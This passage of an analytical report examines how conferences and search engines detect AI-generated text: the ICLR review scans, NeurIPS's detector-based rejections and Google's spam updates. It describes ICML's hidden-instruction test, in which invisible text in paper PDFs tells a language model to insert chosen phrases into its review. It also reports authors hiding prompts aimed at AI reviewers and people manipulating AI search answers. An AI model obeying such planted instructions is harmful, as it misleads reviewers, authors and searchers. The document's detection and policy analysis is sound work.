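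The App Store result has a similar limit. Apple's model rates an app partly on information such as its description, which developers can rewrite. The trial compared two rankings of the same apps, so it could not show what would happen once developers learned what the model rates highly.

Thomas and colleagues warned in 2023 that web authors might begin to optimise for model-made labels, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Bing used other systems to handle spam and misinformation. Microsoft also asked trained assessors to relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and investigated any change in how often they disagreed with the model. In the rare cases when the change was large, investigators sided with the model as often as with the assessors.

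## Field trials at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences have tried AI detection on real authors and reviewers, some of whom lost papers as a result. In this field, a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, one of the largest conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers. An author can meet that requirement with almost no effort by pasting in a chatbot's answer, so conferences can get AI spam from reviewers as well as from authors.

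Three conferences used AI detection in different ways for their 2026 editions. ICLR's organisers used detector scores to choose which papers and reviews to check. ICML tested whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were using it anyway. One track of NeurIPS rejected papers largely on a detector's scores.

### A scan of every ICLR review

The ICLR scan began after Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews that seemed unusually wordy and asked for odd statistical analyses. He offered a reward on X for a scan of the conference's submissions, and Pangram's chief executive replied the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Pangram could download all the papers and reviews because ICLR publishes them. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the totals as 19,490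 papers and 75,800 reviews.

Pangram labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them lightly AI-edited, 1 in 5,000 moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 heavily edited, but none fully AI-generated. If ICLR received about 10,000 reviews in 2022, as it had the year before, the detector probably mislabels fewer than 0.03% of human-written reviews as fully AI-generated. That would mean at most 23 mistakes among the 75,800 reviews, so errors on purely human writing cannot explain the 21%.

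The control does not cover reviews that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI, which ICLR allowed. The 3.1% error rate that Saha and colleagues measured for such reviews would change the estimate only slightly. Even if every reviewer who wrote their own review had polished it with AI, about 19% of reviews would still be fully AI-generated.

A bigger uncertainty concerns reviewers who formed their own opinions and let a model write them up. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram classified AI-polished reviews as AI-written significantly more often if the reviewer had also given the model the paper, or had not told it to preserve the content. They warn that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. The scan is good evidence that AI supplied most of the wording in about a fifth of the reviews, but much weaker evidence that those reviewers had not read the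 papers.

Pangram also had a commercial interest in the result, and Emi ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. The report found that reviews with more AI text gave papers higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to models that tend to flatter. But reviewers who put in little effort may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI, and the scan cannot distinguish between these explanations.

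ICLR's organisers said they would use detectors to pick out suspicious papers and pass them to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers (ICLR, 2025). Because detectors can be wrong, the organisers would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Area chairs would also identify very poor reviews, and the reviewers responsible could have their own papers rejected.

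ICLR later reported in its retrospective that it had rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions for procedural or content violations. The 779 include rejections for reasons other than AI use, so the total does not show how many began with a detector's flag.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML put each reviewer under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned large language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. Everyone under the ban had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

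To enforce the ban, the organisers used a hidden-instruction test. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how it worked:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. They drew two phrases at random for each paper.
3. They added text to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in any review it wrote.
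4. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases.
5. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.45 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. A false match is somewhat more likely, because a review may contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence. If a review contained eight, they would make 28 pairs, and the chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs would be 28 in 14.45 billion, or about 1 in 516 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews that ICML received under the ban contained eight, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 1 in 10,000, which is also the organisers' own approximate estimate for the whole conference.

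*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and explains why a reviewer's style does not affect this calculation. People who write their own reviews do not know which phrases the organisers drew, so writing fluently or formulaically does not make them more likely to match those phrases. A detector that relies on style, by contrast, can wrongly flag the same person every time.

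The dictionary has to be large, however, to avoid chance matches. Rao and colleagues took about 38,000 ICLR reviews from 2021 and 2024, when nobody had applied the test to them, and drew one of 1,000 rare technical terms for each. About 0.4% of the reviews contained their term by chance. At that rate, ICML would have falsely flagged about 210 reviews. When they drew from about 110,000 made-up citations, each a surname and a year, the rate fell to zero.

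ICML's test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed from the reviewer pool 51 people who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because an author who was reviewing in return for the submission had broken the ban. Kim and colleagues count 398 such reviewers, so some of them and their co-authors had more than one paper rejected. The organisers had established only that the reviewers used a model after agreeing not to, and stressed that they had not judged the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

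### What the ICML test missed

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This rate doesn't measure the share of all breaches of the ban that the test would catch. Agarwal and colleagues said the test might catch only the most careless ones, in which a reviewer gives a model the PDF and pastes its answer into the form.

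ICML's test flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under its ban on language models. It caught 506 reviewers, fewer than 5% of the roughly 11,000 who worked under the ban. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed 732 reviewers who had worked under the ban, leaving out those already caught, and 165 of them (22.5%) admitted that they had used a language model. If the survey was representative, the test caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule.

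The true share may be lower still. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews and estimated that only 52% of those on papers under the ban were human-written, with the rest AI-generated or mixed. Given the 2022 control, Pangram is unlikely to have mistaken unaided writing for AI text often enough to explain such a large gap, unless reviewers' own style has changed a great deal. Some respondents may have hidden their AI use even in an anonymous survey, or people who had broken the rule may have been less willing to answer.

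Both estimates count every use of AI, including polishing a sentence or asking a model to explain a proof. The test was meant to catch pasted reviews, but nobody knows how many there were, so it's unclear what share it caught. Several survey respondents praised the test but said it was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

### Did banning AI make a difference?

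ICML also ran a randomised trial, which gives rare evidence about whether a ban has any effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to each of about 1,900 reviewers who would accept either one. In samples of 500 reviews from each group, Pangram labelled 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore raised the share by about 13 percentage points, but roughly half of the reviews under it still contained AI text.

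In a separate comparison, a random tenth of the papers whose authors allowed AI-assisted reviewing were moved to the conservative policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

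These results are some evidence that AI does not make reviewers much more generous, because if it did, the permissive policy should have raised scores. They are not conclusive, because many reviewers used AI under both policies, and a modest effect on individual reviews could disappear in the average.

Fear of being caught was not the only reason reviewers obeyed the ban. Of those who explained why they had avoided language models, 62% mentioned the rules. Some respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Obeying the ban means spending more time on each paper, and reviewers who ignore it will probably escape detection. Those who had used a model inappropriately often blamed their workload, which detection does not reduce.

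### The trust objection

NeurIPS treats uploading papers to chatbots as a breach of confidentiality, and in 2026 it ran a similar test to enforce its ban on the practice. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap based on a presumption of bad faith damages the relationship that peer review depends on.

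The test also confused him. When he found hidden instructions in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted them to influence an AI reviewer, as some authors have done, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding instructions in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

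Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, thought the test put too much blame on reviewers for wider problems in peer review. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes are ordinary academic prose. If NeurIPS used the same ones in many papers, as Atito's finding suggests it may have, ICML's guarantee against false matches would not apply, because that guarantee depends on drawing phrases separately for each paper, at random from a large dictionary. The organisers would not discuss details, saying that doing so would make the test less effective.

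Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test and shared its method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden prompts were workable and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for them. He said people were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. Pasted reviews also damage trust, so the objection applies most strongly to the secrecy, which led Auer to suspect an innocent author. Announcing that hidden text comes from the organisers would make such mistakes less likely, but it would also warn the reviewers the test is meant to catch.

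### How NeurIPS scored position papers

The NeurIPS position paper track publishes arguments about what machine-learning researchers should do. For 2026, its chairs required papers to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI, and the chairs checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026).

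Pangram divides a long document into windows, normally 250 to 350 words long. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A paper can score 100% even if people wrote some of it, because a flagged window can contain both human and AI text.

With normal windows, 42.7% of the 2026 submissions scored at least 90%, up from 11.9% in 2025. It is hard to explain this rise without greater AI use, because the style of position papers would not change so much in one year by itself. But the detector can flag a 300-word window because of a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs repeated the analysis with smaller windows. They also tested ten "position papers" written by ChatGPT to see how many AI-written papers the smaller windows would miss.

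| Window size | Submissions scoring at least 90% | ChatGPT papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | not reported | 0 of 10 |

The chairs chose 100-word windows, accepting lower recall in exchange for more precise evidence. The recall estimate of seven out of ten is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With the smaller windows, the share of real submissions scoring above 90% fell much more steeply than the share of ChatGPT papers. If all the high-scoring submissions had been like the ChatGPT papers, about 30% of submissions would have stayed above 90%, but only 12.7% did. Many of the others probably mixed human and AI writing, which had looked like AI throughout when checked in larger windows.

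The chairs combined the scores with other evidence to reach their decisions.

| Score | Other evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
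| 80% to under 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

In all, they rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and ordinarily allowed no appeal. For another 123 papers, authors had until 15 June 2026 to show that they had followed the policy.

### How well the chairs tested the detector

The chairs' best evidence against false accusations came from 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had accepted in 2022. None scored as high as 50%. Even with no errors in 159 papers, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 submissions if all of them were human-written. Pangram's other tests suggest the actual rate may be far lower, but a sample of 159 papers is too small to establish that.

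FAccT's accepted papers may also differ from the full range of NeurIPS submissions, which includes work by weaker writers. More importantly, nobody could have edited the 2022 papers with ChatGPT. The policy allowed copy-editing, so the chairs needed to know how Pangram classifies papers that people wrote and then edited with a model.

The test used one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers, which GPT-5.5 proofread, copy-edited and rewrote, among other tasks. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits but flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as having the model write a passage from a one-sentence plan. When the model completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if AI had written 20% or less. However, finding no errors in ten samples of a given kind of edit is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%.

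Requiring many flagged windows protects authors more than that figure suggests. Suppose Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of copy-edited windows and the errors were independent. A paper with 20 windows would then have at least 80% of them flagged less than once in a million times. Saha and colleagues make a similar argument about the NeurIPS decisions, but warn that errors within a paper may not be independent, because the same author's style runs through every window. If Pangram mistook the writing of one copy-editing author in 50 for AI text in every window, it would wrongly flag 2% of such papers, however many windows they had. Only a test on whole papers with known, permitted AI editing could rule this out, and the chairs reported no such test.

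A detector's verdict can change with the amount of text it scores, according to one published complaint. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that its writer says involved no AI. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the entire essay, including that section, as 100% human. One mistaken passage would not have been enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper, but the case is a reason to doubt that a confident score for one passage settles who wrote it.

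### The critics and the burden of proof

A critic on Reddit objected that NeurIPS had used an uncalibrated detector, so a score of 0.75 might not mean a 75% chance that the text was AI-generated. The chairs did not report checking this for position papers. The critic also ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%, according to a summary by Pulse Augur. These scores do not prove that Pangram was wrong, because the chairs may have used AI to write those papers. None of the scores was high enough to reject a paper on its own, but 69% would have been enough if the authors had declared that they used no AI.

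Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes another objection to that rule for undeclared use, that its reasoning was circular. The chairs' only reason to disbelieve an author's declaration was the detector's score, yet they used the supposedly false declaration to justify a lower threshold for rejection. An author who truthfully declared no AI use could therefore have a paper rejected at 50%, while one who admitted using AI was normally safe below 80%. In the chairs' defence, none of the 2022 papers reached 50%, so such a score does cast doubt on a declaration of no AI use. But that doubt comes entirely from the score, so it isn't additional evidence.

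The rule about other rejected papers has a similar weakness. If Pangram wrongly flags a paper because of someone's writing style, it will probably flag their other papers too, so a second flag is not independent confirmation of the first.

The chairs argued that authors should carry the burden of proof. Reviewers cannot tell from a finished paper whether its authors checked every line that AI produced, and checking it for them shifts the work to volunteers. People who use AI heavily, even responsibly, should therefore keep records of their work. The chairs asked the 123 authors for a version history that identified the paper before AI editing, just after the largest AI edits, and at final submission. Authors had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes.

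A version history is better evidence than a detector's score because it shows how the paper developed. It can show that an argument was in the draft before a model was used, though not where the author got the argument. The chairs expect such records to become routine, but the policy they quote for this first round had not told authors to keep them, and someone whose software saved only the latest draft would have had little to show. The chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence. They do not appear to have published the results of the appeals, so nobody outside the track knows how many of the 123 papers complied with the policy.

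Authors whose papers scored from 80% to just under 90%, with no other evidence against them, could present their drafts, but an author whose paper scored 92% normally could not, even with a complete version history. A violation is more likely when the score is higher. But if a detector consistently misjudges someone's style, that person's papers will have the highest scores, and a version history would be the best way to discover the mistake.

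### What a flag proves about one person

The three designs provide different amounts of evidence about an individual.

| | ICLR scan | ICML test | NeurIPS position papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software finds | Wording typical of AI | Two randomly drawn phrases | Wording typical of AI in most windows |
| What a flag shows | A model probably supplied most of the wording | A model read the paper and its output reached the review | A model probably wrote or rewrote much of the paper |
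| Risk of a false flag without AI use | Probably below 0.03% per review | About 1 in 10,000 for all reviews together | Below 1.9% per paper |
| Further evidence before a penalty | Faults that an area chair found | A manual check of the match | None for 77 papers |

ICML had by far the strongest evidence against individual reviewers, because someone whose review contains both phrases cannot plausibly blame the result on an unusual writing style. But the phrases prove only that a model processed the paper, which breaks a complete ban but not a rule that allows some uses. The same test flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under ICML's permissive policy, and the organisers took no action because those reviewers were allowed to give papers to a model. The phrases could not show whether a reviewer had asked the model to explain the paper or to judge it.

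ICLR avoided this difficulty by punishing faults in the text. An invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, and the accused can check the evidence. But this approach needs people to do the checking. Spending ten minutes on each of the 15,899 reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated would take area chairs about 2,650 hours. They would still have no grounds to act against a review that was accurate and polite but of no use to the authors.

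## Search engines: from judging authorship to judging purpose

A conference can ask authors for their drafts, but a search engine ranks pages from millions of websites and has little information about most of their owners. It can rank a page so low that hardly anyone sees it, so it seldom has to accept or reject one outright. Google does this with much low-quality material and also penalizes sites that break its rules.

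### Google's layers of defence

Google's core ranking systems handle every search and mainly assess individual pages, though some signals cover a whole site. A useless page should rank low even if nobody has identified it as spam. Google revises these systems several times a year in what it calls core updates. These updates are not penalties, and a site can drop in the rankings because Google now rates other sites higher.

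Google uses separate software to check for violations of its spam policies. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) quotes Google as saying that these systems run constantly. Google announces a spam update when it notably improves them. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Human reviewers can also penalise a site through a "manual action". Google notifies the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration.

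Google pays quality raters to judge samples of search results according to published guidelines. A rater's verdict does not change the page's ranking. Google uses the ratings to check how well its systems work, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, says they also help train those systems. Other search companies, including Microsoft for Bing, now get some of their ratings from language models.

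### Why Google stopped asking who wrote a page

Google's older spam rule covered content generated automatically to manipulate rankings. In March 2024 the company replaced it with a rule on scaled content abuse, which covers pages mass-produced for the same purpose, however they were made. Google described the new rule as being in the same spirit, but the company no longer has to establish that a machine did the writing.

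Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) explained that mass production had grown more sophisticated and that it was not always clear whether a page was produced purely by automation. A rule against automation would have required Google to determine how much of each page a person had written.

The new rule is also fairer to honest users of AI. Suppose two sites each publish 5,000 pages written by the same language model. One belongs to a parts supplier, which turns its own test measurements into a page about each part. The other publishes a page for each of 5,000 popular searches without answering any of them. An AI-text detector would flag both sites, but only the second breaks Google's rule.

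### What software has to infer

Software cannot observe why someone published a page, so it has to infer the purpose from other evidence. The structural classifier in *SlopShape*, for instance, can recognise an AI-written company blog post but cannot determine why the company published it. Google's examples of scaled content abuse suggest what evidence to look for. They include pages copied or translated from elsewhere, pages stitched together from other sites, text that contains search keywords but makes little sense, and groups of sites that hide how much one owner is publishing. Copying and shared ownership leave traces that software can find. It is much harder to determine whether a page adds value, because that depends on what searchers wanted and what other pages already cover.

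Connections between sites can reveal more than their wording. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites consisting mostly of machine-written prose and found 18 that shared one advertising account, on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to a single fictitious author, and together they had published more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 near-identical sites carried no advertising, but all linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to raise search rankings. Any single article from either group could have passed for an ordinary blog post.

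A commercial motive is a much weaker sign of spam. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their web sample, but also behind 59.9% of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Only 3.1% of the mostly machine-written sites had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of the others, which suggests that they depend more on one-off visitors. But since most of the other sites had no such links either, a missing link is weak evidence of spam.

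Google still considers authorship when it assesses pages. In January 2025 the company added 11 pages on spam to its rater guidelines, including their first definition of generative AI. That April, according to PPC Land, Google directed raters to identify pages whose main content came from automated or generative tools and potentially give them the lowest rating. Google's guidance for site owners points to a section of the rater guidelines on main content with little effort, originality or added value. A rater who follows that section should not mark down the parts supplier merely for using AI, but a rater in a hurry may find AI-like wording easier to spot than a lack of value.

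### The 45% reduction

Google predicted that its March 2024 changes, together with earlier work, would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. On 26 April 2024 it raised the figure to 45%.

The figure comes from Google's own evaluations, for which the company chose what to count as low-quality and how to measure it. Its announcement gave neither a definition that outsiders could apply nor the original share of low-quality results. A 45% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of results to 5.5%, or from 1% to 0.55%. The figure also includes improvements Google had been making since 2022, so it does not show how much the new update or the new spam rule contributed. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reports that Google also issued widespread manual penalties that month to sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content, which makes the effects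 even harder to separate.

### The updates of 2026

Google announced seven core and spam updates to its search results in 2026. The dates and durations below come from Google's status dashboard, except the length of the November update, which comes from *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026).

| Update | Start date | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| March spam update | 24 March | 19.5 hours |
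| March core update | 27 March | 12 days |
| May core update | 21 May | 12 days |
| June spam update | 24 June | 2 days |
| August spam update | 18 August | 2 days, 16 hours |
| September spam update | 24 September | 13 days, 16 hours |
| November core update | 10 November | 14 days |

The durations measure how long Google took to introduce a change, not how much spam it removed. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* that Google gave no reason for the long September rollout and did not disclose which sites or how many searches it affected. According to PPC Land, Google also published no list of targets for the August update, so nobody outside the company can say whether that update was aimed at AI content.

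Site owners and consultants try to infer the targets from the sites that lost traffic. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by a search-marketing consultant, describes four unnamed sites that fell sharply in August. One was a shopping site built automatically from Amazon product data and links, with blocks of text that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. It disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 searches. Another had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them generated from templates, but it also had user contributions that looked genuine. Its rankings fell across several sections, so the update may have hurt the site's useful parts along with the rest.

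These cases are anecdotes. The consultant started with sites that had fallen in the rankings and then looked for faults, and both sites had obvious problems besides AI text. A fair test would list AI-heavy sites before an update and compare their later rankings with those of similar human-written sites.

Readings of the November core update have the same weakness. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) likened it to Panda, Google's 2011 campaign against thin content, and pointed to losses in templated sections of websites. Google called the November update a regular one.

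### Spam aimed at AI answers

Google now answers many searches with AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, and offers a chatbot-like AI Mode. Both draw on web pages, which gives people a new reason to publish misleading ones. On 15 May 2026 the company extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google as saying it wanted to clarify that the policies cover all of Search. PPC Land points out that the change applied existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones.

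People had been influencing these answers for at least a year. In May 2025, search marketers noticed that AI Overviews were citing companies' own promotional articles as authoritative sources. A BBC journalist later got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to state that he had won a hot dog championship in South Dakota, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Gizmodo also reports that Google withdrew some health summaries in January 2026 after The Guardian found dangerous inaccuracies in answers to liver-related searches. That was a different kind of failure, since Gizmodo mentions no attempt to manipulate those answers, and a spam policy does not prevent a model's own mistakes.

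A manipulated AI answer may do more harm than a spam page among ordinary results. Someone with ten links can compare them and skip any that look suspicious, whereas an AI summary may present a false claim as fact. The manipulation may also lack large volume, one of the easiest signs of spam to measure. Google has to work out whether a favourable mention of a product is a sincere recommendation or disguised promotion, and the two can use the same words.

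Writing such a rule is faster than building software to enforce it. PPC Land notes that Google announced its site reputation policy in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Google first penalized manipulative links by hand, then introduced an automated system called Penguin in 2012 and moved to its current spam software in 2022.

### A dispute over purpose in Europe

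Google's site reputation policy shows how contentious judgements of purpose can be. It covers material from outside companies that a trusted site publishes mainly because the site already ranks well. Google's example is a medical website that hosts a page advertising casinos. The tactic works because Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so the owner can rent out the site's reputation.

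Publishers objected to losing search visibility because of their commercial partnerships. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was treating publishers fairly under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google ‘demoting’ some publishers in search results* (2025). The Commission had found indications that Google was using the policy to demote news media and other publishers.

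After talks with the Commission, Google changed its enforcement in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August, manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results for people searching there. Google may instead treat the section in question as separate from its host site, so it ranks on its own merits over time. The penalty still applies elsewhere. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* cites a Reuters report that the change was meant to settle the investigation, which could have ended in a fine.

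Google said it was still concerned that an overly broad use of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to search quality. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, likewise treats the change as bad for users. However, separating a casino page from the medical site that hosts it also removes the advantage of the site's reputation, though more slowly and without a penalty. If this works, European searchers may lose little. Google has published no comparison of the two methods.

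Google also explained that its reviewers judge purpose by considering whether a section matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same material appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. Under these criteria, a news site could run a cooking section by a named freelancer, with links that earn commission, if the editors visibly supervised it. An unsigned article about cannabis oil, copied from an online marketplace and hidden on a business publication's website, would probably lead to a penalty outside Europe. Software can pick out suspicious sections, but Google leaves the decision to people and describes such reviews as rare. The method would be slow and expensive to apply to millions of AI-written pages.

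### How much AI text reaches searchers

The marketing agency Graphite has published some of the most widely quoted estimates of how common AI text is online. It estimates that about half of new articles are AI-generated (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). AI articles were much rarer in Google's results, at 12% in Graphite's study of May 2024 and 14% in a follow-up described by UTS (2026), an Australian university.

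The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things.

| Source | What it counted | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Web pages, August 2026 | Any AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% |
| He and Govindan | Websites archived January–July 2026 | Mostly machine-written prose | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | Websites in Bing results, 2025 | Mostly machine-written prose | 13.6% |
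| Axios, citing Graphite | New articles, blog posts and lists | Mainly AI-written | About 50% |
| UTS, citing Graphite | Articles in Google results | AI-generated | 14% |

All these estimates depend on detectors. Suppose a detector flags 14% of articles. If it catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share of AI articles is about 11%. If it catches only 60% but wrongly flags no human ones, the true share is about 23%.

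*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for both false positives and missed AI text. It estimates the false positive rate mainly from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, and recall (the share of AI text that detectors catch) from texts of known origin. The corrected estimate is better than the raw share of flagged pages, but it still depends on the detectors missing today's AI text about as often as they missed the AI text in the test set.

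Estimates of trends are especially prone to error because detectors can miss more AI text when new models appear. He and Govindan's system caught nearly all the test sites they made with the website builder Wix in 2025. It missed all 67 that they made after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, though the commercial detector Pangram identified them. He and Govindan therefore treat their estimates as minimums. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half for over a year, which could reflect a real plateau or a detector that misses newer models. Even if the plateau is real, the AI share of the whole web would keep rising for a time as new pages joined the older, mostly human-written ones.

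The studies also measure whether AI wrote a page, whereas Google's policy concerns why the page was made. Their AI share includes a plumber's AI-written website but not the thousands of useless pages a company pays people to write. A search engine could remove most of its spam without much changing the amount of AI text in its results.

### Do the updates have lasting effects?

This record may show that Google's defences work, because AI spam seldom reaches the top results. AI-written articles make up half of new articles but only 14% of ranked ones, which is consistent with this reading. Graphite's *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks* also found that pages with more AI text ranked lower on average, and that purely AI-written pages made up only about 3% of results.

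Part of the gap comes from the age of the articles. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so their AI share would be lower than that of new articles even if Google ignored quality. If half the ranked articles were that old and AI had written half of the rest, the AI share would be 25%. That is still well above 14%, but the remaining gap of 11 percentage points is less than a third of the 36-point gap in the raw comparison.

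Links may explain more of the gap. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the group with the highest scores and 27.5% in the group with the lowest. Search engines have long used links to judge importance, so a new AI-written site might rank poorly because few sites link to it. In that case the ranking system would still have worked, but the poor ranking would not be evidence that the spam updates contributed anything.

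Results from Bing are less encouraging. He and Govindan searched for 10,000 how-to questions and found at least one mostly machine-written site among the top ten results for 43.8% of them. Within the top 20, these sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others. That suggests Bing barely demoted them once they had reached the top 20. However, the study did not capture sites that Bing had pushed below that point, and it does not show how Google would have ranked the same sites.

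The rival reading is that each update works only until spammers adapt or return with new sites. GSQi describes spam updates as patches for material that the core ranking systems missed, and Google needed four in 2026. But the number of updates doesn't show which reading is right. Publishing another site costs almost nothing, so even a successful defence would need regular changes.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) offers one of the few independent comparisons of Google's results over time. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the websites in its results changed little. On average, only 35.7% of the web addresses that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024, so an update can rearrange many results without making them noticeably better. According to the study, averages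 may hide improvements for particular searches. Ratings of whole websites would also miss a useless page on a reputable site.

The evidence best supports a limited version of the first reading. Wholly AI-written articles are much less common in Google's results than among new articles, and age alone probably does not explain the difference. It is not known whether spam updates helped cause it, or how long any effects of those updates last.

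### What outsiders would need

To tell whether an update reduces spam lastingly or only temporarily, researchers would need the results for the same random sample of real searches just before the update, just after it and several months later. People who did not know the date or rank of each page would then judge whether it was spam. If the share of spam fell after the update but climbed back before the next one, the improvement would have been temporary.

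The sample could be fairly small. If 5% of results were spam, 10,000 independently chosen results would give an estimate accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, enough to detect a 45% reduction easily. A real study would need more results, because those for the same search are not fully independent, and its judges would have to agree on what counts as spam.

Researchers could still mistake changes in the web itself for effects of the update. Google could rule this out by keeping a small random share of searches on the old system for a few months and letting outsiders compare the two sets of results. Researchers would also need to know how many times people saw each page, since a spam page ranked first matters more than one ranked fiftieth. A confidential list of demoted sites would let them measure false positives and check whether the same owners came back under new names.

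Collecting search results independently has become harder. Google's spam policies forbid automated searches without permission, including searches to check rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company found this on 8% of its pages, and another, Ahrefs, estimated 5–20%, depending on the provider. Errors of that size could hide the effect of an update. In *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, Schwartz (2026) suspected that discussion of the core update was unusually muted because tracking tools were struggling to follow it.

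Researchers could use the new European rules to test one penalty. A page with a manual action under the site reputation policy now faces demotion in New York but not in Paris. Researchers could compare its rankings in both cities before and after 30 August 2026, if Google or the affected publishers told them which pages to follow. The European Commission has also ordered Google to share some search data, but SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA* (2026) describes the recipients as rival search engines, not researchers studying spam.

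## Video and music services: judging accounts and payments

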